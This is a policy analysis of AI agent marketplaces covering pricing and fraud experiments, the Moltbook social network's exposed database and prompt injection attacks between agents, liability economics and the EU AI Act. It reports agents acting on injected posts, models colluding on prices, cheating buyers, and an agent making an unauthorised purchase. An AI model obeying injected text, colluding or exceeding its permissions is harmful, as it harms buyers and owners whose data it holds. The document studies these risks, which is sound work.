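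Diagon's payment rule guaranteed the worker half of the agreed price and let the customer's agent decide on the rest after seeing the work. The customers' agents underpaid for 14% of the work that was objectively good enough. Liu and colleagues told agents to be honest or collaborative, but this did not consistently help. They did not report a version in which a third party decided the payment, which would have tested the rule more directly. Their results are also only indirect evidence about safety, because they measured trade and payment.

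Instructions to behave well had weak effects in BazaarBench as well. The ordinary instructions already told agents to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and keep personal information private. All five models still tried to promise one item to several buyers. Adding sales targets and deadlines increased those attempts from 71 to 107, although the new instructions did not tell agents to break any rules. Along with the failed ban in the Cournot market, this suggests that a code of conduct has little effect unless the operator's software enforces it.

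### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The security company Tenable describes it as a Reddit-style site where agents check in every four hours to read and write posts. An agent needed a person's approval to send private messages, but not to do most other things.

The operator had made basic security mistakes. Researchers at another security company found a key in the site's public code within minutes, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Anyone with the key could read and change the entire database. That was enough to take over any account on the site, Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports. The exposed records also included more than 35,000 owners' email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, according to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*.

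Moltbook's controls on who could join were just as weak. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only 17,000 human owners behind them, or about 88 agents each. Moltbook had no limit on how fast someone could register new agents, and people could post while pretending to be agents.

The site's basic design created another danger, even if nobody broke in. In prompt injection, someone writes text so that an agent reading it will treat it as instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls this risk structural on a network of agents, because agents read what other agents write. The stakes were high because some owners had given their agents access to passwords and private data. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel, quoted by Fortune (2026), warned that "these systems are operating as 'you'".

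Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments over 72 hours at the end of January. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) lists 506 prompt injection attacks, about one for every 45 posts and comments. The rate depends a lot on the sample and on how attacks are counted. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an individual researcher's later analysis of 137,014 items, reports a rate of 10%. One account made 27% of the attacks in that researcher's first sample but 3% in the full one.

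These figures count attempts, most of which may have failed. Separate evidence shows that agents did act on strangers' posts. The Decoder reports that researchers at Zenity Labs published posts linking to their own harmless page, and that more than 1,000 different agents followed the links within a week.

People deserve a large share of the blame, since the most prolific manipulators had been "instructed to have this behaviour", as a researcher explains in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*. But the operator was also at fault. It set no limit on registration, so a banned attacker could have come straight back with new accounts. Only the operator could have prevented a stranger from taking over an agent's account through the database, because better training of the models would not have stopped it.

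Moltbook closed the hole after outside researchers reported it, according to Okta's *Agents run amok*. The first repair was incomplete, and Neowin reports that Wiz could still alter posts afterwards. AISTR's *What Is Moltbook?* adds that the site shut down for a time and reset every agent's key. These changes protected the database but would not stop an agent from posting an injection in the normal way. It is unclear whether the operator also began to screen posts or limit registration. Simula's researchers saw spam and cryptocurrency promotion increase over time, but that may have had nothing to do with the repairs. Nobody ran the same agents on a similar site with stricter rules, so there is no way to tell how many of the 506 attempts the operator could have prevented.

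### How much depends on the model

Changing the model can make as much difference as changing a rule. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, varied only the models, keeping the market and prompt the same. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. In theory, competing sellers would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round, while sellers acting as one monopolist would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20. Lee measured the share of this profit difference that the sellers captured, so average earnings of 0.14 would be about half.

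When all four sellers ran on Claude, they captured 79%, compared with 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT. The GPT sellers raised prices above even the monopoly level and lost customers, so their result was not good for buyers either. Lee concludes that collusion is "a property of the model", but the experiment never varied the rules, so it could not have shown whether they also affect collusion.

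| Experiment | Same models, different rules | Same rules, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Enforcement cut the collusion score by 0.9 to 1.7 points | Scores ranged from 2.8 to 3.6 with no rule in place |
| Bansal and colleagues | Longer search results cut customers' benefit by 4% to 65% | Manipulative sellers got almost nothing from some models and often all the payments from others |
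| Wang and colleagues | Not tested | After orders to cheat, 16% to 55% of deals were completed with a missing or overstated item |
| Lee | Not tested | Sellers captured between 0% and 79% of the gains from collusion |

Only the Cournot experiment allows a comparison of rules and models on a single scale, and there the rules had a slightly larger effect than the choice of models. The smallest effect of enforcement on any combination of models was a little larger than the biggest gap between combinations. But that experiment used just three models. Lee's range is much wider, and a different choice of models might have reversed the result.

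BazaarBench provides the best evidence that the model matters. Under ordinary instructions, the five models were fairly close, with a missing or overstated item in 13% to 20% of their sellers' deals. When sellers were ordered to cheat, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14% to 55%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 13% to 16% under the same rules and orders. In this case, whatever OpenAI changed between the two models seems to have protected buyers far better than the platform's checks did. Manipulation tests by Bansal and colleagues also found differences between models. Some businesses put false credentials or prompt injections in their descriptions, which had practically no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but easily fooled GPT-4o and two small open models.

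Platform rules matter even when the model is good, because a rule's effect depends on the model. The same change to the search results barely reduced customers' benefit with one model but eliminated most of it with another. An operator that tests a rule on one model therefore cannot assume that it will work for another participant's agent, which may use a different model.

The mix of models in a market also affects how collusive it is and whether prices settle, and no developer or participant chooses that mix. In Lee's experiment, markets with Gemini sellers were more collusive than the single-model results would predict, and markets with Claude sellers were less collusive. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from ever settling. An operator could see these effects in the prices and could ask which model each agent runs on. Deciding which seller to penalise would be harder,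 because Gemini tended to push prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek undercut it slightly and earned more from the higher prices.

### What simulations leave out

Apart from Moltbook, all this evidence comes from artificial markets. Wang and colleagues warn that their figures are not estimates of fraud on a live platform. Several experiments also used small or cheap models. Lee deliberately used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. More capable agents might compare offers more carefully or collude more skilfully. Small details of the set-up can also affect results. Lee notes that in earlier work, harmless-looking changes to a prompt's wording affected how much agents colluded.

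Simulated participants also have few ways to respond to a rule. The agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from earlier deals, and no owner stepped in to correct an agent that kept overpaying. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect that firms could learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger a fine, which would make enforcement less effective over time. None of the experiments included a rival platform with looser rules. If one repair marketplace starts requiring gas licences, the unlicensed contractors may move to another that doesn't. That would look like a success in an experiment on the first marketplace alone.

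## The case for making the operator pay, and the objections

Better platform rules can prevent harm, but that alone doesn't mean the operator should pay when harm occurs. In the repair case, the contractor who botched the gas work is more to blame than the marketplace, and the buyer could have asked to see a licence. The argument for making the operator pay has four premises:

1. An operator can prevent some harms more cheaply than the other parties can.
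2. It will not do so unless it bears enough of the loss.
3. The people directly at fault often cannot pay, or nobody can find them.
4. Whoever governs other people's conduct for profit should answer for the results.

The first three premises come from the economic study of law and concern incentives, while the fourth is a claim about fairness. Accepting only the first three leads to a narrower duty for the operator than accepting all four.

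### The cheapest way to prevent an accident

Comparing the parties by cost goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace the search for fault with simpler rules that put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". The aim was to minimise the total of three kinds of cost. Primary costs are the injuries plus whatever people spend to avoid them. Secondary costs depend on who bears the losses, because a loss that would ruin one family does less damage when thousands of people share it. Tertiary costs are those of running the legal system.

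To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose that gas jobs arranged through the repair marketplace lead to 20 accidents a year, each causing €40,000 of harm, or €800,000 in total. There are three possible precautions.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Accidents prevented | Harm avoided | Cost per accident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator checks contractors' licences | €100,000 | 15 | €600,000 | €6,667 |
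| 400 buyers each make the same check | €400,000 | 15 | €600,000 | €26,667 |
| Developer retrains the model | €2,000,000 | 5 | €200,000 | €400,000 |

The operator's check produces a net gain of €500,000 for everyone combined. If nobody else checks, the buyers' own checks produce a net gain of only €200,000, because 400 people repeat the same search. Once the operator has checked, the buyers have nothing left to find. Retraining costs ten times as much as the harm it prevents.

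The table leaves out the contractors, who could prevent most of these accidents at almost no cost. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, point out that the wrongdoer is normally the cheapest avoider. A malicious user can refrain from uploading a fake sex video at no cost, while the platform has to pay for staff or software to find it. Likewise, an unlicensed contractor can choose not to bid for gas work. The operator is therefore the cheapest avoider only among the parties left when the law fails to deter the contractor, so the first premise depends on the third.

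An operator also has to be able to prevent the harm. Spier and Van Loo think a platform's influence over who meets whom is a good sign that it can, because a platform that already picks matches can add safety to its criteria fairly cheaply. The repair marketplace picks every winner. They also note that Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely by automated means, which suggests that screening on a huge scale is feasible. Gas work is harder to screen in one respect, because a program can look up a contractor's licence in a register but can't tell whether the contractor will tighten the pipe properly.

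### Would the operator check anyway?

The operator compares the €100,000 cost of the check with the part of the €600,000 saving that it would receive itself. If s is the share of each loss that the operator bears, the check pays for itself when

s × €600,000 ≥ €100,000

so s must be at least one sixth, or about €6,667 of each €40,000 accident. An operator that bears less than this and cares only about profit will skip the check.

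Lost business can make up part of that share, leaving less for a court to impose. If each accident costs the operator €2,000 in lost business, it already bears a twentieth of the loss, and legal liability has to add only €4,667. But the operator also earns commission from unlicensed contractors. If turning them away costs it €50,000 a year, the total cost of the check rises to €150,000 a year, and the operator will act only if it bears at least a quarter of the loss.

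Optimists expect the market to solve the problem. Spier and Van Loo discuss an influential argument by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that sellers of widely used products have good reason to make them safe even without liability, because customers pay more for safe products and avoid dangerous ones. The figures in the repair case seem to support this. If the buyers themselves get hurt, the 15 preventable accidents cost each buyer an average of €1,500 a year. The operator could charge each buyer €250 to cover the check, and buyers should be glad to pay it.

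Spier and Van Loo give several reasons why such a bargain might not happen. Some victims are neighbours who never use the marketplace, so the operator gains nothing by protecting them. Buyers may underestimate the danger or be unable to tell whether anyone checks licences. Even well-informed buyers may not get enough safety if they differ in how much they value it. The operator will try to please buyers who are undecided about joining, and these buyers may care less about safety than those who would have joined anyway.

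The market pressure could become weaker or stronger when agents do the buying. The agents in Magentic Marketplace usually took the first offer, which gives a marketplace little reward for having careful sellers. In BazaarBench, though, buyers' agents usually cancelled when an inspection revealed a problem. Agents might push operators to improve if they compared marketplaces' accident records before posting a job, but the experiments gave them only one marketplace to use.

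A more basic objection is that liability may not make anyone safer. Spier and Van Loo report that a well-known study by George Priest, covering many industries, found no connection between the growth of product liability lawsuits and accident rates. Smaller studies of aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines didn't find a clear effect either. Regulation and other factors were changing at the same time, which may have hidden an effect. Still, the one-sixth threshold assumes that an operator makes the calculation and acts on it, and there is little direct evidence that companies respond to liability that precisely.

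### Contractors who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who can cause more harm than they can pay for will do too many risky things and take too little care. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

Suppose an unlicensed contractor earns €500 from a gas job that has a 2% chance of causing a €40,000 accident. The expected harm is €800, so a contractor who had to pay in full would turn the job down. But a contractor with only €5,000 to lose faces an expected penalty of €100 and would take the job.

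Such a contractor also has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, seven tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the person would never have paid without insurance. For the contractor with €5,000, the share would be seven eighths.

Agent platforms can make it harder to find the person responsible. If registering a new agent is as easy as it was on Moltbook, a contractor can abandon an agent with a bad record and register another.

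Kraakman (1986), *Gatekeepers*, the classic work on what to do when direct penalties fail, examines when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. Accountants and lawyers are standard examples because they can stop some frauds by refusing to sign a client's accounts or draft its documents. An operator can similarly stop an unlicensed contractor by refusing to register it. Reinier Kraakman regarded penalties on the wrongdoer as the normal strategy and gatekeepers as an addition. A gatekeeper's refusal also achieves little if the wrongdoer can use another gatekeeper, which is a particular worry when an agent can join another marketplace in seconds.

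If contractors are easy to find and carry enough insurance, there is little economic reason to make the operator pay. The next question is what to do when contractors can pay for only part of the damage.

### How much should the operator pay?

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a platform that safe and harmful firms use to reach customers. Harmful firms gain more from each deal than safe firms do, but the harm they cause exceeds the value of the deal. The platform can keep them out by charging a higher fee per deal, or by paying for audits that catch and block some of them.

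A higher fee helps only if the harmful firms leave first. Suppose that a gas job is worth €500 to an unlicensed contractor and €320 to a licensed one, who spends more on training and equipment. As before, an unlicensed contractor has a 2% chance of causing a €40,000 accident. A licensed one has a 0.2% chance. If contractors never pay for accidents, any fee high enough to drive out the unlicensed ones also drives out the licensed ones. Making contractors pay part of the damage changes this, because the unlicensed ones cause ten times as many accidents per job.

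| Contractor pays per accident | Unlicensed contractor's gain per job, before the fee | Licensed contractor's gain per job, before the fee | Best amount for the operator to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €500 | €320 | €31,000 |
| €5,000 | €400 | €310 | €30,500 |
| €10,000 | €300 | €300 | €30,000 |
| €15,000 | €200 | €290 | Nothing |

The two kinds of contractor gain equally when each pays €10,000 per accident. Hua and Spier calculate this threshold by dividing the difference in gains by the difference in accident risk, here €180 ÷ 0.018. If contractors pay less than this, the operator has to rely on audits. Above the threshold, a fee of almost €300 would make unlicensed contractors leave. The operator might still prefer a lower fee that keeps everybody, in which case some liability is needed to make it choose the higher one. If one contractor in ten is unlicensed, that liability is no longer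 needed once contractors can pay about €11,650 per accident.

The best amount in the first row is less than the full €40,000 because the operator's fee is less than the gain from a job. When contractors pay nothing for accidents, the operator charges €320, the most that a licensed contractor will accept. Each job done by an unlicensed contractor creates €500 of gain and €800 of expected harm, a net loss to society of €300. If the operator owes €31,000 per accident, it expects to pay €620 for such a job. After its €320 fee, it loses €300, the same as society, so it has the right incentive to audit. If it owed €40,000, it would lose €480 per job and spend too much on audits.

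The general formula is

operator's payment = d − w − (1 − g/b) × (t − w)

where d is the harm from an accident, w is what the contractor pays, g and b are the accident risks of licensed and unlicensed contractors, and t is the turning point. It applies only while w is no higher than t.

The difference between €300 and €480 is the €180 the unlicensed contractor keeps after paying the fee. Hua and Spier count this as a benefit to society, like any other profit. That is debatable when the profit comes from illegal gas work. If the profit is not counted, the operator should pay the full €40,000.

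These results apply to victims who had no say in the deal, such as the neighbours. If the buyers are the ones at risk, they can refuse to hire anyone, and Hua and Spier find that the operator should usually pay less. The amount depends on how much of the harm buyers consider when deciding whether to hire. Suppose contractors pay nothing and buyers can see how thoroughly the operator audits. If buyers consider half the harm, the operator should pay €22,000. If they consider more than about 78% of it, the operator should pay nothing, because demand for a safe marketplace already gives it enough reason to audit.

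But buyers often can't see the audits. Hua and Spier find that some liability is then useful even if buyers fully understand the danger, because without it an operator could save money by auditing less than its customers expect. This case seems closest to the repair marketplace, where a buyer's agent sees bids and profiles but not the vetting behind them.

Other economists reach less favourable results. Hua and Spier acknowledge that platform liability often reduces safety in models where sellers choose how careful to be. In Yuta Yasui's model, buyers who know that the platform will compensate them give less attention to which sellers are safe, so a seller gains less from a good reputation. That is a real risk with established contractors who depend on their reputations, but it matters less with contractors who can discard an agent and start again under a new name. Those contractors are the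 reason for holding operators liable.

### What fairness adds

Even with the licence check, five accidents a year will happen. The argument from incentives doesn't justify making the operator pay for these, because the check could not have prevented them. If it should pay anyway, the reason has to be something like the fourth premise. The operator takes a commission on every job, including those that end in an explosion, and it sets terms that neither side can negotiate.

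Another reason to make the operator pay is that it spreads losses, which reduces what Calabresi calls secondary costs. The five remaining accidents cause €200,000 of harm. If the operator pays and passes the cost on, each of the 400 buyers pays €500 a year, which is much easier to bear than a sudden loss of €40,000. But ordinary accident insurance could also spread the loss, without involving the operator.

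Another difficulty is the size of the burden. A 3% commission on a €500 job is €15, so the operator would need the commission from 2,667 jobs to pay for one accident. It could raise its fees, but it would then be acting as an insurer without having chosen to. The premise also doesn't cover a marketplace that charges no fee, though its rules can be just as dangerous. Spier and Van Loo, who defend platform liability on economic grounds, deliberately take no position on how much fairness should count.

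The legal choice is between strict liability, which applies even to a careful operator, and negligence. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that both can motivate a platform to take efficient precautions. The better rule depends largely on how the platform makes its money.

Shavell's analysis favours a negligence rule when the defendant has limited funds, because under that rule taking proper care removes all of the defendant's liability, not just part of it. If a court charged a careless operator for a share of all 20 accidents, doing the check would save the operator that share of €800,000, and it would do the check even if it bore only one eighth of the loss. But victims of the five remaining accidents would get nothing from an operator that had done its check. Anyone who wants those victims to have a claim against the operator needs the fairness premise or the argument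 about spreading losses.

### Should the developer pay first?

Much of the writing on AI liability starts with the model developer instead. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also uses the cheapest-avoider test. Developers control a system's design, training data and safety protocols, while users typically lack the expertise to change how it behaves. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built a safeguard against unauthorized purchases. Only OpenAI could repair the safeguard, and one repair would help every user.

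Victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, so Haykel suggests shifting the burden of proof. If an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice and someone got hurt, courts would presume the developer was liable unless it could show otherwise.

Haykel also refers to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about much larger harms. Weil would hold developers strictly liable for some AI harms, and would let courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe. His reasoning resembles Shavell's. No company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so the law has to make it pay for the risk earlier.

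Retraining by the developer looks much more worthwhile once the figures include other marketplaces. It costs €2 million and prevents five accidents on this marketplace, but if the same model runs on 100 similar ones, retraining prevents 500 accidents and avoids €20 million of harm. It becomes worth the money at ten marketplaces, and at more than 60 it costs less per accident prevented than the licence check. In that case, the developer should bear the cost of the accidents that retraining would prevent. Such a case is plausible, since in BazaarBench the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 protected buyers from cheating more than the platform's checks did.

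This is a good argument for making developers pay for faults in their models, but a weaker one for exempting operators. Haykel's application of the cheapest-avoider test mainly compares developers with users, and a marketplace operator can do things that neither of them can. For example, if the operator never asks whether a particular contractor has a gas licence, the developer can't supply that information by training the model. Gabison and Xian also favour AI providers over users as the cheapest avoiders, but observe that providers can't anticipate how people will deploy their systems and may not want to accept a risk of unknown size. A provider couldn't anticipate, for instance, a two-second bidding rule on someone else's marketplace.

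If retraining and licence checks prevent different accidents, each party can pay for the accidents it could have prevented. It is harder to decide who should pay when either precaution alone would have been enough, because then only the cheaper one is worth taking.

### Careless participants

If the operator pays for accidents, buyers and contractors may stop trying to avoid them. This challenges the first premise, because participants can take some precautions more cheaply than anyone else.

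Suppose instead that the accidents happen because buyers know their boilers are old but don't mention it. Describing the boiler in the job posting would cost each of the 400 buyers €20 in time and trouble, or €8,000 in total, and would prevent 12 accidents. The operator could prevent them only by inspecting every home, at a total cost of €200,000. In this case the buyers should bear the loss, and an operator that had to pay would waste money on inspections or stop accepting gas jobs.

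Gabison and Xian explain why responsibility might start with participants. Someone who delegates a task should choose a suitable agent and supervise it, with more supervision for riskier work. An agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. They warn that making only an orchestrator liable does nothing to improve the agents that work under it. Likewise, if a marketplace operator pays for everything, a contractor has no financial reason to fix an agent that bids for work it isn't qualified to do.

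The operator doesn't have to pay for the whole loss. In the original example, bearing one sixth of it is enough to make the operator check licences, so the people who hire contractors or do the repairs can bear the other five sixths. But if the contractor has no money, an injured person may then receive only €6,667 of their €40,000. Negligence liability is a reasonable compromise, because a careless operator can owe the full amount, while participants still bear some of the loss when the operator has been careful.

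The victim's own carelessness can reduce a claim, and in some US states it can defeat it. Haykel worries that developers will use such rules to avoid paying, by arguing that the user was at least half to blame. Operators could try the same argument, but it would be weak against a buyer whose only mistake was to trust a marketplace to send someone qualified.

### Excluded contractors and small marketplaces

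An operator that fears lawsuits may turn away good contractors along with dangerous ones. In the repair example, the licence check is worth €500,000 a year after its cost. If it wrongly excluded licensed contractors and prevented more than €500,000 of useful work a year, it would do more harm than good. The operator would lose only its commission on that work, so it might not care.

Hua and Spier's model partly supports this objection, since too much liability leads to too many audits. But when they allow for mistakes, they find that the best level of liability stays the same or goes up, because an operator that keeps blocking safe firms loses their fees and becomes reluctant to audit. This reasoning is less convincing for a marketplace with far more contractors than jobs, because if the operator rejects one contractor, another will take the job and pay the same commission.

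Spier and Van Loo argue that fears of this kind should affect how high damages are and whether liability is strict, but should not rule out liability altogether. That seems right, though damages are a clumsy way to protect an honest contractor whom the software has rejected by mistake. Van Loo (2020) adds in *The New Gatekeepers* that a badly designed law that makes companies police others can give them broad, unaccountable power. Companies can also exclude contractors to suppress competition, so a contractor needs a way to challenge exclusion.

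Liability may also favour large operators. Suppose a second marketplace has a tenth of the first one's trade, with 40 buyers and two accidents a year, but the licence check still costs €100,000. The check would prevent an average of 1.5 accidents, or €60,000 of harm, so it isn't worth making. Under strict liability for the full loss, the small operator would skip the check and pay €80,000 a year, or €2,000 per buyer. The large one would pay €100,000 for the check and €200,000 for its five remaining accidents, or €750 per buyer, so it could easily undercut the small one.

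Part of that difference is fair, because the small marketplace has four times as many accidents per buyer, and customers arguably should pay more to use a more dangerous service. Under a negligence rule, a court that weighed costs against benefits would not expect the small operator to make the check. That would protect competition but leave the operator's customers at risk. A shared service would be better than either outcome. If ten small marketplaces split the cost of one licence check, each would pay €10,000 and prevent €60,000 of harm.

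Hua and Spier also find that the best level of liability can be lower for competing platforms than for a monopoly. A marketplace that competes for customers already has some reason to be safe, at least if customers can tell which marketplaces are safer.

### Liability or regulation?

Liability can fail against a new operator with few assets for the same reason it fails against the contractor. If the company behind the repair marketplace has only €50,000, it cannot lose more than that, so it will not spend €100,000 on a licence check even if a court would hold it liable for every accident.

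Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that whether liability or regulation works better depends on four things: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. The first factor favours liability for many platform rules, because the operator knows more about their risks than a regulator does. A regulator could easily require a gas licence but is unlikely to notice that a two-second bidding window favours careless contractors. The operator can see this in its own records, and liability gives it a reason to look. Hua and Spier likewise doubt that one set of safety standards could suit very different platforms.

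The risk that victims won't sue is often a reason to favour regulation over liability. An explosion leaves a victim with an obvious injury and a reason to sue. If pricing agents collude and overcharge a million buyers by €2 each, the harm is €2 million, but no single buyer has much reason to sue, or even a way of knowing about the overcharge.

The law can also combine safety regulation with liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators have imperfect information and some defendants escape lawsuits or can't pay. For the repair marketplace, that could mean a legal duty to check gas licences, which an inspector could enforce before anyone got hurt, along with liability for dangerous rules that no regulator had thought to ban.

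## The operator's place in the EU AI Act

A legal duty to check gas licences has to fall on a specific party. The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), places most of its duties on the provider of an AI system and its deployer. An operator can be either, both or neither, depending on how its marketplace works.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and follows EU product safety law in basing the rules for a product on its purpose. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It attaches a long list of duties to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Companies behind chatbots and image generators mainly have to disclose that AI is involved, and most other systems carry almost no duties.

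The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its existing definitions cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, although the Commission's thinking is "only preliminary". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones.

### Providers and deployers

Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Under Article 3(4), a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional activity, so one firm can be both a provider and a deployer.

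The Act also uses the word "operator", but only to mean providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few similar parties. Running a marketplace does not make a company an operator in that sense.

On the repair marketplace, a firm that sells bidding agents to contractors is a provider, and a contractor who runs one is a deployer. A property company that hires through a buyer's agent is also a deployer. A householder who does the same has no deployer's duties, because the Act exempts purely personal use. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows this exemption in its marked-up text. There may therefore be no one who has a deployer's duties for a householder's agent.

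The marketplace's operator did not develop any of these agents. It is also hard to argue that the operator uses them under its authority, since it can exclude an agent but does not choose the agent's goals. The argument is stronger for the operator of an orchestration system. An insurer whose orchestrator sends part of a claim to another firm's agent is using that agent for its own business, even though the other firm runs it.

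An operator does have duties for its own AI. If it ranks bids with a machine-learning system it built, it is both the provider and the deployer of that system. If it gives every householder a ready-made buying agent, it is the provider of that agent.

### Becoming a provider after the fact

Article 25 turns a distributor, importer, deployer or "other third party" into the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

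- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
- changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

Changing the purpose matters most for agents. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) explains that a general-purpose agent is not high-risk merely because someone could use it for high-risk work. If an employer sets it to screen job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier then has to help the employer, which under amendments made in July 2026 includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and allowing tests, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

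A marketplace operator could be the "other third party". If it installs general-purpose agents and tells them to choose workers, it has changed their purpose. But if it only opens a category for gas repairs and participants send their own agents, the participants decide what those agents are for. An interaction rule does not obviously modify an agent either. The two-second limit, for example, changes the conditions under which agents bid but not their software.

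An agent's provider may assess it carefully and later find the assessment out of date because a marketplace changed how many search results it shows per page. In Magentic Marketplace, longer lists of search results greatly reduced what some models achieved for their customers, although nobody had altered the models. Article 25 does not clearly require the marketplace's operator to warn anyone about such a change.

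*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sees more legal exposure for operators. It discusses general-purpose agent platforms, which customers can use for any purpose and which differ slightly from marketplaces. It advises operators of these platforms either to exclude high-risk uses by both contract and technical means, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee applying. Otherwise, a customer's high-risk use might make the operator legally responsible as a provider.

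Hacker and Holweg's reading is easier on operators. They think only a specific purpose makes a system high-risk, so a company that supplies a general tool without naming such a purpose is not the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, discussed below, classification also depends on the purpose the provider has defined. On this reading, the provider's duties would more often fall on the customer, though Nannini and colleagues' advice is still a sensible precaution.

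They also mention a lesser role that may suit a marketplace better. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or processes used in it. The agreement covers the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppose a recruitment agent finds candidates through a freelance marketplace. The agent's provider may need the marketplace's logs, and the marketplace is arguably supplying a service used in the system. The operator would have to share information but not write safer rules. Since the July amendments, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

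### Could an operator do the deployer's job?

Article 26 lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. Article 27 adds a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, and Article 50 contains disclosure duties that also apply to systems that are not high-risk. The table shows whether an operator could practically perform each duty for agents that belong to participants. It omits two duties, one that applies only to public authorities and one that applies only to police use of biometric identification.

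| Deployer's duty | Could an operator do it for other people's agents? |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use (26(1)) | Only in part: it can block some forbidden uses but cannot see an agent's settings |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system (26(2)) | In part: its staff can hold or cancel a deal but cannot correct an agent's plan |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it (26(4)) | Only for data that the marketplace supplies, such as listings and search results |
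| Monitor the system, stop using it if it is dangerous, and report serious incidents (26(5)) | Largely, for what happens on the marketplace |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them (26(6)) | Yes for messages and deals, no for an agent's internal logs |
| Tell employees about high-risk AI at work (26(7)) | No, only the employer can |
| Use the provider's information in any data protection assessment (26(9)) | Only for personal data that the operator handles itself |
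| Tell people when high-risk AI makes or assists decisions about them (26(11)) | Yes, if participants declare which agents are high-risk |
| Cooperate with the authorities (26(12)) | Yes |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use (27) | Yes for the marketplace's own procedures, no for an agent's private instructions |
| Disclose emotion recognition, biometric sorting, deepfakes and some published AI text (50(3) and 50(4)) | It can attach a label, but usually has to rely on the participant to declare the content |

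An operator could add most by monitoring, because it sees every buyer's deals on the marketplace. Hacker and Holweg doubt that people can monitor agents in real time when they make many quick decisions in parallel. An operator could at least install a circuit breaker that halts gas jobs after a run of complaints, but the operator would still need to know what behaviour is normal. Article 26(5) relies on the provider's instructions for that, so an operator would have to demand a copy from each participant at admission.

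Simply transferring these duties from the deployer to the operator would be a mistake. Overseeing an agent properly requires knowing what its owner told it to do. On a marketplace, that could mean giving one company the confidential bidding instructions of competing firms. The logs are also split between the contractor and the operator, so each would have to keep its own part.

Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess who will be affected, what could harm them and what to do if harm occurs. This looks like the best fit for a rulebook, but it applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary repair marketplace would usually be exempt, even if it were the deployer of a high-risk system.

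Article 50 also requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with AI. Its application to agents is disputed. Hacker and Holweg argued in April 2026 that an agent that emails a restaurant need not identify itself, because the staff read its message without interacting with the system. The Commission took a broader view in its draft guidelines on Article 50 the following month. Nugteren explains in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the draft treats an exchange of actions as an interaction. If a provider can't tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent has to disclose that it is artificial wherever such interaction is likely. The law firm COBALT reports that the Commission has since published guidelines on the article. A marketplace could make compliance easy by labelling every message an agent sends, but Article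 50 does not require this of a company that only carries the messages.

### Rules that are not AI

All these duties apply only if there is an AI system. Under Article 3(1), such a system operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions or recommendations. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, excludes software that automatically carries out rules written solely by people.

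The two-second rule seems to fall under that exclusion, because a person wrote it and the code that applies it neither learns nor infers. A written ban on unlicensed contractors is even further from being AI. Writing either rule therefore does not make someone a provider or deployer, however dangerous the rule is.

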